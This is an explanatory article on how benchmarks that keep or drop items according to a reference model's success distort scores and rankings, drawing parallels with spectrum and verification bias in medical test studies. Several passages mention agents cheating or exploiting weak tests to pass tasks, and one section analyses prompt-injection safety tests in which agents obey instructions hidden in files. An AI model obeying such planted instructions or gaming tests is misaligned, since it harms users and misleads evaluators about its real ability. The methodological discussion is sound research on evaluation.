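# Selection bias in AI benchmarks whose items are kept only when a reference model succeeds

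## Benchmarks whose items were screened by a model

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what a model can do. For many recent benchmarks, developers use a model to help select the questions. They draft a pool of questions, run the model on it and keep the questions on which the model succeeds. This removes questions with wrong answer keys and tasks that nobody could finish. It can also remove valid questions that were too hard for the screening model, and the published score may then describe only the questions that suited that model. Statisticians call this kind of error selection bias. Verification bias, a related and well-studied error in medicine, affects studies of diagnostic tests.

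### From a pool of items to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. GSM8K, for example, stands in for multi-step mathematical reasoning, with grade-school word problems as the task and exact-match accuracy as the metric. Its problems are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible problems, so it matters how the developers picked them. In 46.2% of the benchmarks, the developers chose at least some items by a stated rule, and in 17.1% they drew at least some at random.

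An item is one such question or task. In a quiz-style benchmark, it is a question and its answer. Items for agents (models that act through tools, for instance by reading files or running code) contain more. In *APEX-Accounting*, by Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), each item has a prompt, the files needed to answer it (7.5 on average), a reference answer written by an accountant and a rubric of about 14 pass-or-fail criteria.

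The gold label is whatever the benchmark treats as correct: an answer, a test suite, a rubric, or a verdict such as "these documents do not answer the question". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many wrong gold labels to the automatic procedures that produced them. Others come from older datasets, whose mistakes later benchmarks copy without checking, and some belong to questions with no single best answer. In agent tasks, the tests are often at fault. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe a programming task whose tests check for particular strings and log formats that are not in the instructions, so a correct program fails. An item is valid if a solver can complete it as stated and its gold label is correct.

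Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right after someone alters the input or applies pressure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists some mundane alterations: tools that time out, databases that return their fields in a different order, and reworded requests ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"). A robust accuracy figure means little without the score on the unaltered tasks, so *AndroidReality* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, reports both scores and the drop between them. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), two models each scored 64.0 on the same unaltered office tasks, but one model's score fell almost three times as much as the other's when the tasks were altered.

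A candidate item is a question or task that has not yet been screened for a benchmark. During screening, scripts usually check that the files and tests work, people review some or all of the items, and a model attempts or judges the items. The reference model is the one whose result decides whether an item is kept. The tested models are those whose scores the finished benchmark reports, and they may include the reference model. A success filter keeps a candidate item only if the reference model succeeds on it or agrees with its gold label, while a failure filter keeps it only if the reference model fails.

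### Keeping what the model gets right

Developers use success filters for three different purposes, and the purpose shapes the rule.

One purpose of screening is to catch wrong labels. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests whether a model that searches a set of documents will decline to answer when the documents lack the answer. Each question has a gold label of "answerable" or "unanswerable", and a separate model, Gemma 4 31B, checks every candidate. It keeps an answerable question only if the scenario does not reveal the answer and the passages retrieved for the question contain the information needed. It keeps an unanswerable question only if neither a search for the underlying fact nor a search for the question finds the answer. People also read all the unanswerable candidates and dropped 21 malformed ones, some of which mentioned game items that do not exist. The finished benchmark has 700 answerable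 and 300 unanswerable questions.

*EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of epidemiology questions, shows several models each answer option with its assigned label and the cited evidence. The models vote on whether the label fits the evidence and don't have to answer the question. Checking a label this way is presumably easier than finding the answer, so this kind of filter should lose fewer hard items than one that requires a model to solve them.

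Full counts of what such checks reject are less common. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives them for a benchmark that tests whether agents still do a task correctly when someone has tampered with material they read. A tampered version of a task stays only if a judge model finds the tampering sufficient for the outcome under test and a classification step confirms the version's label for the type of tampering. Of 1,491 versions, 101 failed the sufficiency check and 47 the label check, which left 1,343.

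A model's disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a 2026 audit of cybersecurity quizzes, flagged a question whenever at least half of the models chose the same answer and the answer key gave a different one. An automated verifier then checked 998 flagged questions and found 238 wrong keys, 653 correct ones, 16 cases where the key and the models were both wrong, and 91 it could not settle. The auditors used the flag only to decide which questions to check. Deleting every flagged question would have removed more than two sound questions for each bad one.

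Another purpose of screening is to show that a task is feasible. A single success is enough, since it demonstrates at least one route to a pass. Failure is inconclusive. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) points out that a command-line task that every agent fails may be hard or may be broken, and the score is the same either way. Running the task author's own solution instead of a model is not a sufficient check, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), because the author's script may never touch the paths an agent would take, and so it can hide faults in the environment. Beam's developers discarded every task that a strong model failed to solve within k attempts, as well as tasks that the agent passed by cheating.

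The tasks in *ProgAgent* (2026), like Beam's, were for training. Its developers ran a model repeatedly on 250 candidate tasks, each in several sizes, and kept the 215 for which the share of successful runs was above 0 and below 0.8 at every size. The lower bound is a success filter and the upper bound is a failure filter, and the 35 rejections are the total for both filters. Developers have an extra reason to use the lower bound in training, because a model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from. That reason doesn't apply to benchmarks, where a valid task that goes unsolved still gives information about what models cannot do.

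Whether a question is kept can depend on how many attempts the model gets. To select training data, *Aryabhata 2* (2026) has a model generate one solution to each science or mathematics question. If the answer does not match the key, the model gets four more tries, and then sixteen if those also fail. The question is accepted if any of the answers matches.

Developers of robustness and safety tests also screen tasks so that they can attribute an agent's failure on an altered task to the alteration. They first run the task without the alteration to check that the agent wouldn't have failed anyway. Zhang and colleagues did this for the tasks underlying their benchmark, where clean runs had to confirm that each task was solvable and that its checks passed. They kept 90 of 111 designed cases, but two human reviewers also examined every case, so the total does not show how many cases the clean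 runs alone eliminated.

*ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter filter. It tests whether agents stay within what a task permits, and it pairs each ordinary case with an altered one that has the same instruction and grading criteria. The reference agent runs the ordinary case k times, and the case goes forward only if every run meets all the task criteria and none triggers any criterion for prohibited behaviour. The altered case is screened for a safety failure, so the reference agent must both finish the task and show the prohibited behaviour in every construction run. The benchmark has 300 pairs. Yao and colleagues do not report how many candidates they rejected.

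In *PIPES*, Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026) ran Gemma 4 31B IT on 300 tasks from VitaBench, an existing benchmark of delivery orders, in-store services and travel bookings. They kept a task if the run ended without an error and yielded a test case that passed three separate audits by a model, even if the agent had not completed the task perfectly. This produced 135 test cases: 69 from 100 delivery tasks, 38 from 100 in-store tasks and 28 from 100 travel tasks. They then used the same 135 test cases, all built from Gemma's runs, to test a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

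*AgentPerturb* attributes failures to the alteration by running every tested model on both the clean and the altered version of a task and comparing the two results. It keeps tasks even when a model fails the clean version, as the clean scores of 64.0 show.

### Keeping what the model gets wrong

Failure filters instead keep tasks that models usually fail, so that a benchmark stays hard enough to tell strong models apart. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, and the best score exceeded 90% on 13 of them. To address this, they built Harbor-Index, a small set of hard tasks drawn from the whole collection. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) attempted each of 6,627 tasks three times under each of two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 18 trials per task. The filter kept tasks on which at most 33% of trials succeeded,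 or up to six successes if 33% means one third. This left 1,311 tasks.

A model auditor then cut the 1,311 tasks to 307 by checking whether the instructions matched the tests and whether the difficulty was genuine. Fourteen human reviewers reduced these to just over 110, a senior panel chose 100, and a last round of repairs and rejections left 82. The human audit rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. This is to be expected, because models fail tasks with faulty tests, so a filter that keeps tasks models fail will also keep broken ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports the same pattern in image recognition, where screening for images that models get wrong raises the share of wrong labels.

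Other failure filters differ in how much they remove. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of office document tasks, discards only the tasks that all three of its reference models solve. Benchek and colleagues selected tasks in groups, with each group belonging to one fictional company. From a pool of 599 candidates, they kept the ten companies whose 16 hardest tasks were most difficult for three reference models, for a total of 160 tasks. They warn that this may lower the scores of those three models and related models.

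### One task under several rules

In a hypothetical task, an agent is given a folder of a supplier's invoices for March and must report what the company owes. The correct answer, which is also the gold label, is 1,840 euros. A credit note in a separate file cancels part of one invoice, and an agent that overlooks it arrives at 2,090. Suppose the reference model has a one-in-five chance of noticing the credit note on each independent attempt. The chance that this valid item gets into the benchmark then depends almost entirely on the screening rule.

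| Retention rule | Chance that the invoice task stays |
|---|---|
| A single answer must match the gold label | 20% |
| At least one of 4 attempts must succeed | 59% |
| At least one of 21 attempts must succeed | 99% |
| All of 3 undisturbed runs must succeed | 0.8% |
| At most 6 of 18 trials may succeed | 95% |

The 21 attempts are the sum of the 1, 4 and 16 attempts in *Aryabhata 2*. Under the first rule, the developers would most likely blame the rejection on a bad label, even though the label was right and the model made a careless mistake. The rule in *PIPES* does not fit in the table because a run that ends with 2,090 gives a wrong answer but no error, so the task would always pass that step.

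If we remove the credit note from the folder but leave the gold label at 1,840, solvers can no longer reach that answer except by a lucky guess. The four rules that require a success correctly reject the task, but the failure filter keeps it.

### Selection bias

Selection bias is a systematic error that arises when the way cases enter an analysis is related to what the analysis measures. A diet study that ignores everyone who quit will overestimate the diet's benefit if people quit because they were not losing weight. Losing participants at random makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

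Let V be the valid candidate items for a benchmark and K the retained ones, and assume for now that every item in K is valid. The benchmark reports the tested model's accuracy on K, but the target quantity, which the score is supposed to estimate, is often the model's accuracy on V. If every item in V had the same chance of getting into K, the two accuracies would agree apart from sampling noise. That is unlikely under a success or failure filter. The invoice task's chance of entry, for example, depends on how hard it is for the reference model, and it may well be hard for a tested model for the same reason. The two accuracies can then differ, and screening a larger pool by the same rule will not remove the difference.

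Whether the filter causes selection bias depends on what the developer claims to measure. If a developer reports accuracy "on tasks that Gemma 4 completed undisturbed", the number describes the kept tasks, and the filter introduces no selection bias. Selection bias arises when the same number is presented as accuracy on office tasks in general.

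## How dropping the items a model fails changes a score

A success filter inflates a score when it rejects valid items and the tested model does worse on those items than on the ones that stay. A formula gives the size and direction of the error.

### The size of the error

Suppose a filter retains a share π of the valid candidate items. Let μ1 be the tested model's accuracy on the retained valid items and μ0 its accuracy on the rejected valid items. Its accuracy on all valid items, μ, is the weighted average of the two:

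μ = πμ1 + (1 − π)μ0

If every retained item is valid, the benchmark reports μ1. Subtracting μ gives the error:

μ1 − μ = (1 − π)(μ1 − μ0)

Suppose a filter keeps 800 of 1,000 valid tasks. A model that passes 70% of the kept tasks and 30% of the rejected ones has a reported score of 70%, but it passes only 62% of all the tasks. The 8-point error equals the share of tasks rejected, 0.2, times the 40-point gap between the model's pass rates on kept and rejected tasks.

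*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) uses the same weighted average to compare two models. Both π and μ0 are hard to find. Developers know what share of all candidates they kept, but π is the share of valid candidates they kept, and the rejected items include both valid and broken ones. Finding μ0 requires running the tested model on rejected valid items. Even without μ0, knowing π limits the possible accuracy on all valid tasks, because μ0 must lie between 0 and 1. In the example, that accuracy must be between 56% and 76%.

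The strictness of the retention rule greatly affects the score. Suppose half the valid tasks in a pool are easy, and both the reference model and the tested model pass them 90% of the time. The reference model solves each of the other tasks on one attempt in five, the same rate as for the invoice task, and the tested model passes 30% of them. Within each half, the two models succeed or fail independently. The tested model therefore scores 60% on the whole pool. The table applies the earlier retention rules to this invented pool.

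| Retention rule | Valid tasks retained | Reported score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer must match the gold label | 55% | 79.1% | +19.1 |
| At least one of 4 attempts must succeed | 80% | 67.7% | +7.7 |
| At least one of 21 attempts must succeed | 99.5% | 60.1% | +0.1 |
| All of 3 undisturbed runs must succeed | 37% | 89.3% | +29.3 |
| At most 6 of 18 trials may succeed | 47% | 30.0% | −30.0 |

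Giving the reference model more attempts reduces the error because fewer valid tasks drop out, while requiring three consecutive successes increases it. The failure filter in the last row halves the tested model's score.

The argument that success filters overstate what models can do therefore rests on three premises: the filters reject valid items, tested models do worse on those items than on the retained ones, and readers take the score to cover all valid items. If the filters reject no valid items, 1 − π is zero. If tested models do equally well on rejected and retained items, μ1 − μ0 is zero. If readers want to know only about the retained items, the score needs no correction.

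### Valid tasks that every agent fails

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* gives direct evidence that a filter can discard valid tasks. The researchers examined the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The record covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. On 125 of the tasks, no agent had an honest pass, meaning a pass in a trial whose prompt did not invite cheating. A filter that required at least one honest pass would discard all 125. The researchers ran a series of checks on these tasks to find out what the failures meant.

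| What the checks found | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The task author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults account for at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents can pass only by exploiting a weakness in the tests | 4 |
| None of the above, and the author's solution passes every recorded run | 78 |
| Not enough evidence to certify that the task is solvable | 21 |

Two tasks with a pass rate of zero show how different these failures can be. Agents attempted iron-codex 33 times without an honest pass, and half of the failed attempts produced more than 275,000 output tokens, yet the author's solution works. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure fault before the agent had done any real work.

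The 78 certified tasks make up 62% of the 125 discarded tasks. For 53 of them, certification rests on a single run of the author's solution, which shows that the tests accept one correct solution but not that they would accept every correct one. The other 25 have two or more such runs. Some of the 21 uncertified tasks may also be sound. The valid share of the discarded tasks therefore ranges from 20% (25 tasks), if only those with two or more runs count, to 79% (99 tasks), if all the certified and uncertified tasks count.

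Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model scores 60% on a benchmark containing only the other 514 tasks, all of them valid. Adding the 78 certified tasks as failures gives 308.4 passes out of 592, or 52.1%, so the filtered score is 7.9 points too high. Adding only the 25 tasks with repeated runs gives 57.2%, and adding all 99 that might be valid gives 50.3%.

Other pools could lose more or less. People wrote the Terminal-Bench tasks to be too hard for the best agents, so the pool probably holds more valid but unsolved tasks than an ordinary set of questions would. But no agent in the record solved any of these 125 tasks, and a filter that gives one reference model a few attempts would reject many more. In the audit of cybersecurity quizzes, the answer key was also correct for most of the questions where models' answers differed from it.

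A better-chosen pass-rate threshold would not solve the problem, because many sound but difficult tasks have pass rates similar to those of flawed ones. The Terminal-Bench record includes 555 submissions that were not added to the benchmark. Those that reviewers rejected as ambiguous had a mean pass rate of 0.17, and those with broken or erratic set-ups had a mean of 0.18.

### Whether models fail the same items

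In the Terminal-Bench calculation, μ0 is zero because every agent in the record failed the 78 tasks. A newer model might solve some of them. If it passed a fifth of them, its score on the 592 tasks would be 54.7% and the error would fall from 7.9 points to 5.3. For a model that wasn't used in the screening, μ0 depends on how much models tend to fail the same items.

*AGORA* measured the effect of its failure filter by running two outside models on a random sample of 102 tasks that it had discarded as too easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.2% of them and GLM-5.1 solved 95.1%, compared with 59.4% and 50.0% of the retained tasks. The tasks that were easy for the reference models were therefore also easier for the outside models. If models share difficulty like this, a success filter on the same pool should make scores higher on the retained tasks than on the discarded ones, though nobody ran that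 experiment.

Models' failures overlapped much less on another kind of item. A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone, and *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an attempt to remove legal questions with this flaw. Screening continued until one model, Haiku 4.5, got only 20.4% of the remaining items right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the screening, got 51.5% of the same items right, also with the question hidden. Models may differ more in their ability to pick up clues from the options than in legal knowledge. Even so, this result is a reason not to assume that a tested model scores near zero on the items the reference model failed.

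Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, checked their own data for this kind of skew. They needed 900 Reddit comments about three false claims, split equally between comments that endorsed the claim, corrected it or did neither. GPT-4o picked out likely examples from a pool of 65,173 comments, and a human annotator accepted or rejected its suggestions. Comments that GPT-4o could not classify might never have reached the annotator, so the sample could have favoured comments that are easy for models to classify. To test this, they drew another 900 comments at random from the rest of the pool and ran a different model, BART-MNLI, on both sets. Its mean confidence in its top label was 0.620 on the screened comments and 0.601 on the random ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004) but only 0.13 standard deviations, and the researchers concluded that the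 screening had introduced no meaningful bias.

That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. Confidence is different from accuracy, which could not be computed for the random comments because they had no human labels. BART-MNLI also classified these comments poorly. With the same labels, its macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three kinds of comment equal weight, was 0.33. The screened set also had equal numbers of each kind, while the random set had whatever mix occurred on Reddit. The result is evidence against a large skew, but it cannot show that μ1 and μ0 were close.

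Selecting items for reasons other than a model's success may not cause this skew. *RealSWE* (2026) kept 381 of 1,229 existing coding tasks, mainly based on the information in their descriptions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate was no higher on the selected tasks than on the 848 excluded ones. A filter can discard two thirds of a pool and leave the score roughly unchanged if it does not sort tasks by difficulty.

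### Which items the score is about

A developer can accept all this and still reply that the filter only narrows what the score measures to tasks the reference model can do, and that readers are at fault if they interpret the score more broadly.

Medical researchers have debated a similar problem with diagnostic tests. They usually describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Both can change with the mix of patients, because many diseases come in degrees and tests make most of their mistakes on people near the cut-off for diagnosis. A study that compares very sick patients with very healthy volunteers leaves those people out, so the test looks more accurate than it will be in a clinic. This is called spectrum bias, and the idea goes back to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein.

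Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They used blood samples from 856 participants in a population study in Germany to compare several antibody tests with a laboratory measure of how well each sample neutralised the virus. They then repeated the analysis without the 241 samples that had borderline neutralisation values. Removing these difficult samples raised every test's sensitivity. One commercial test rose from 85.3% to 95.9%, and the researchers' own test for IgG antibodies rose from 89.2% to 98.2%. Unlike a success filter, this exclusion did not depend on the result of any test under study, but it affected the scores as the formula predicts.

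Some researchers object to the word "bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* similarly argues that an estimate from a narrow range of patients is valid for patients of that kind. A benchmark developer can likewise argue that a score on the retained items is valid for items of that kind.

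Usher-Smith and colleagues show how a test's accuracy figures can mislead a doctor when they come from the wrong group of patients. In their hypothetical example, a family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have such an infection. In one report, which compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. On those figures, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of a bacterial infection. In another report, from the general population, the figures were 72% and 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. Both reports may be accurate, but only the second describes people like the doctor's patients, and the difference could decide whether a patient gets antibiotics.

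Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call a difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. They call it a spectrum bias when it also changes what a test result implies about the patient, so that a doctor who uses another group's figures will misjudge the chance of disease. In their data on 1,781 women who had cervical smears, a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by about 12 among women who came for routine screening, but by only 2.3 among women referred to a clinic after an earlier abnormal smear. A doctor at the referral clinic who used the screening figure would be far too confident in a positive result.

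The same test works for benchmarks. The developer's reply holds as long as people use the score only for the kinds of tasks the filter kept. For example, it holds for a company checking only whether an update has broken things its agent could already do, and for a robustness study measuring how much an attack disrupts work an agent can otherwise finish. The reply fails once people apply the score to other tasks or compare it with a score from a benchmark that used a different filter.

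Users can't tell by looking at a task whether Gemma 4 would complete it undisturbed. To find out whether their own work falls in that category, they would have to run Gemma 4 on it, with the same tools and number of attempts. The clinical debate mostly avoids this difficulty, because a doctor can usually see whether a patient has symptoms or came by referral, and so can tell which study applies. The narrower target quantity is well defined, but few people have a reason to care about it for its own sake.

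Readers may not learn that the target is narrower. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* notes that the usual definition of sensitivity does not specify a reference population, and "accuracy" on a benchmark is often just as vague. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for recommendation, search and the prediction of links in databases. Seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. The audit shows that readers can easily be wrong about what a popular benchmark's score covers, but it does not show how well developers document success filters, because these benchmarks used fixed rules and not a reference model.

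### Safety scores can move the other way

So far, a higher score has meant that the model could do more. In a safety test, a high score may instead mean that an agent refrained from doing something, and the error from dropping failed items can then change sign. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result.

In a test where an attacker hides instructions in a file, the safety score might be the share of tasks on which the agent does not obey them. The agent must open the file before it can obey, so the chance that an attack succeeds is the chance that the agent opens the file times the chance that it then obeys. An agent that can do the task is more likely to open the file. One that gives up at the login screen never sees the instructions, and the test may count this as a safe outcome.

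Suppose a success filter retains 70% of the valid tasks. The tested agent reaches the planted content on 90% of the retained tasks and 40% of the rejected ones, and in both groups it obeys the content 30% of the time it reaches it. Its safety score, the share of tasks on which it does not obey, is then 73% on the retained tasks and 88% on the rejected ones. The score over all valid tasks is 77.5%, so the filter makes the agent look 4.5 points less safe than it is. But hard tasks may leave an agent more confused and easier to mislead. If it obeyed 80% of the time on the rejected tasks, its score there would be 68%, and the filter would make it look 1.5 points safer than it is.

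Where the attacker puts the instructions may matter for the same reason. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded less often the deeper they were placed in an agent's task. This could be because agents stop early or because they get better at ignoring distractions during a task.

A success filter affects robust accuracy differently, because this metric requires the agent to finish the task despite the attack. Agents usually fail tasks that are too hard for them whether or not anyone attacks, so removing those tasks should raise robust accuracy. Suppose an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% under attack on the retained tasks, and from 20% to 15% on the rejected ones. If 70% of valid tasks are retained, the benchmark's robust accuracy is 60%, compared with 46.5% over all valid tasks, which makes the agent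 look more capable under attack. The filter also makes the agent look more easily disrupted, because the drop in accuracy is 20 points on the benchmark and 15.5 over all valid tasks.

Whether dropping failed tasks is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. Someone measuring how well an agent resists hidden instructions has good reason to leave out tasks where the agent never encountered them. Recording whether the agent opened the file containing the instructions would be better than filtering by task success, since an agent can read them and still fail the task, or finish the task without reading them.

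### When rankings change and when only levels do

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and an inflated score may not affect that choice. If the gap between μ1 and μ0 is the same for two models, the filter raises both scores by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. If the gaps differ, the filter widens or narrows one model's lead over the other, and a large enough difference can reverse it.

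Suppose model A leads model B by d points on the retained items, which make up a share π of all valid items. B is ahead on all valid items if it leads A by more than dπ/(1 − π) points on the rejected ones. If A leads by 4 points and the filter rejects a fifth of the valid items, B needs a lead of more than 16 points on the rejected items. If the filter rejects only one item in twenty, B needs more than 76 points, which is hard to imagine for two models of similar strength. Li expresses the same condition as a break-even value, d/(1 − π), which the drop in A's lead from the retained to the rejected items must exceed for B to be ahead.

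Li also found a real case in WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict missing links between word meanings in WordNet, a lexical database. WN18RR leaves out 71,094 of the 112,199 meanings that could serve as candidate answers. The model DistMult was slightly better than the model ConvE at ranking the right answer above wrong ones among the retained candidates, but ConvE did better once the excluded candidates were added back. This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models. It did not appear on a second common metric, and it disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded meanings to match the retained ones in number of links.

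Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give a more general condition under which two models keep their order when the mix of items changes. They place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and treat a benchmark as a distribution over that scale. A model's score is its average performance over the distribution, so a benchmark with mostly easy items gives most of the weight to easy items. The mix of difficulties someone wants to test, the intended distribution, may be different. Sun and colleagues measure the difference, W, as the average distance items would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over another changes with difficulty, the lead on the benchmark differs from the lead under the intended distribution by at most L × W. A model that leads by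 more than L × W under the intended distribution therefore also leads on the benchmark.

For example, if the lead changes by at most 3 points per tenth of the scale and the mismatch is 0.1, the filter can shift the lead by at most 3 points. Sun and colleagues compared each of 25 benchmarks with an even spread of difficulty, because they had no particular use in mind for them. The mismatch was 0.10 or more for ten of the benchmarks.

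Sun and colleagues estimate how hard each item is with the simplest statistical model of test difficulty. It gives each AI model a single ability and each item a single difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. The abler model is therefore ahead at every level of difficulty. Under that assumption, filtering items purely by difficulty can change the models' scores and the gaps between them, but not their true order. The order can reverse only if the models have different strengths. For example, one might be better on easy items and the other on hard ones, or different items might be hard for each.

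In practice, rankings have mostly changed little. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262, partly by removing those that nearly all models answered correctly. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.98, and the top three did not change. Li compared three selective subsets of coding benchmarks with the larger sets they came from. Scores and the gaps between them changed, but the analysis did not establish that any reversal in rank was real, and the number of pairs that switched order was within the range that random subsets of the same size produce.

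These subsets came from various rules, and *MMGist* removed easy items, whereas a success filter removes hard ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) came closer to a success filter when it tested how well the easiest tasks alone would rank agents. They did surprisingly well because, in a benchmark with many hard tasks and few easy ones, the "easiest" tasks include many of middling difficulty, which separate agents best. But on USACO, a set of programming contest problems where the easiest and middling tasks overlapped by only 14%, the middling tasks gave a clearly better ranking. A success filter on a very hard pool may therefore preserve the ranking of models, while one on an easy pool leaves tasks that nearly every model passes.

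Model rankings are least reliable where scores bunch together at either end of the scale. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li compared 75 models on the questions it kept from the older MMLU benchmark. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 ranked in a different order on the kept questions than on the full set, compared with 16 to 39 on random subsets. Most of those 261 pairs involved models that were close to guessing on the kept questions. Among models that scored at least 30%, 7 of 595 pairs switched order, which is no more than chance would produce.

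Scores crowding near the maximum can have the same effect. In the antibody study, the best test had a sensitivity of 97.2% and the runner-up 93.9%. After Einhauser and colleagues removed the borderline samples, the sensitivities were 99.5% and 100%, respectively. The first test lost its 3-point lead, although the confidence intervals overlap, so the new order may be due to chance.

Removing hard items can also hide progress. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no items, no amount of repeated testing is guaranteed to detect the improvement. A success filter that rejects every task above a certain difficulty creates such a gap at the top of the scale, so a new model could learn to solve all the rejected tasks without raising its benchmark score.

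## Verification bias in studies of medical tests

A success filter counts an item towards a score only if the reference model succeeded on it. Studies of medical tests often select patients in a similar way, because doctors tend to confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose first test was positive. Statisticians have had a correction for the resulting error since 1983, but it requires doctors to have checked at least some of the patients who tested negative. A strict success filter leaves no equivalent group, because it removes every item the reference model failed.

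### Patients whom nobody checks

Measuring the accuracy of a medical test takes two facts about each patient: the result of the test, and whether the patient really has the disease. The second fact comes from a gold standard, such as a biopsy. In symbols, with T for the test result and D for the disease, sensitivity and specificity are:

sensitivity = P(T positive | D present)

specificity = P(T negative | D absent)

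Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* credits Yerushalmy with introducing both terms in 1947. Two related measures start from the test result instead. The positive predictive value is the share of patients with a positive result who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of patients with a negative result who don't.

Doctors often have good reasons not to apply the gold standard to everyone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives several examples. Surgeons can biopsy the hotspots on a scan for the spread of oesophageal cancer, but a clear scan shows no site to biopsy. Angiography, the best method for finding a blood clot in the lung, is risky enough that doctors consider it unethical for patients who probably have no clot. Sometimes the reason is unknown,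 as in a prostate cancer study where 145 of 1,000 men met the criteria for a biopsy but 54 of those 145 never had one.

If researchers then analyse only the patients who were checked against the gold standard, they leave out most of those who tested negative. This excludes most of the diseased patients the test missed, which makes its sensitivity look too high, and most of the healthy patients it correctly identified, which makes its specificity look too low. Ransohoff and Feinstein called this "work-up bias" in 1978. Begg and Greenes named it "verification bias" in 1983 and worked out how to correct it.

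The UCSF textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* describes an extreme case. A study of appendicitis in children used microscopic examination of the removed appendix as its gold standard, so it could include only children who had had the operation. Surgeons had used pain in the lower right abdomen to decide whom to operate on, so most children without this pain never entered the study. Nearly all the children in the study had the pain, whether or not they had appendicitis, so it had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5%.

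### Patients who get different checks

Partial verification occurs when some patients never receive the gold standard. Differential verification is a separate problem in which every patient gets some check, but the test result influences which one.

The UCSF chapter illustrates the difference with a study of ultrasound for intussusception, a condition in which part of a young child's intestine slides inside the next part. All 44 children with a positive ultrasound had a contrast enema, which shows the condition on an X-ray. Of the 107 with a negative ultrasound, 86 were only observed in the emergency department. The study reported a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 94%. But intussusception can resolve on its own. Suppose nine of the 86 children had intussusception that resolved unnoticed. The study would count their negative ultrasounds as correct, although an enema would have shown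 the condition. If every child had been given an enema, the measured sensitivity would have been 76%.

Here differential verification makes both measures look too good. It can also make both look too bad if follow-up finds disease that appeared only after the first check. Combining the two kinds of check in one table hides the problem, so de Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each. They reanalysed a study of elbow injuries in which patients who could not straighten their arm were supposed to get an X-ray, and patients who could were supposed to get a phone call after seven to ten days. By mistake, 181 patients in the second group had X-rays anyway. From those results, de Groot and colleagues estimated how the test would have performed if everyone had had an X-ray. Its estimated negative predictive value fell below the 97% that doctors wanted before ruling out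 a fracture.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes's method for partial verification uses the checked patients with a given test result to estimate how many unchecked patients with the same result have the disease. Alonzo (2014) sets out the derivation in *Verification Bias*.

Suppose n1 patients test positive and n0 test negative. Doctors check c1 of the positives and find that d1 are diseased. They check c0 of the negatives and find that d0 are diseased.

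The first step is to rewrite sensitivity using Bayes' rule:

P(T+ | D) = P(D | T+)P(T+) / [P(D | T+)P(T+) + P(D | T−)P(T−)]

This replaces a quantity distorted by verification bias with quantities that are easier to estimate. P(T+) and P(T−), the shares of patients who test positive and negative, come from the whole study because every patient took the test, whether or not the result was checked.

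The next step is to find P(D | T+) and P(D | T−), the rates of disease among patients with each result. Only checked patients have a known diagnosis, so Begg and Greenes assume that checked and unchecked patients with the same test result have the disease at the same rate:

P(D | T) = P(D | T, checked)

Under the missing-at-random assumption, doctors may check far more positives than negatives. But among patients with the same test result, the choice of whom to check must not depend on who is actually ill.

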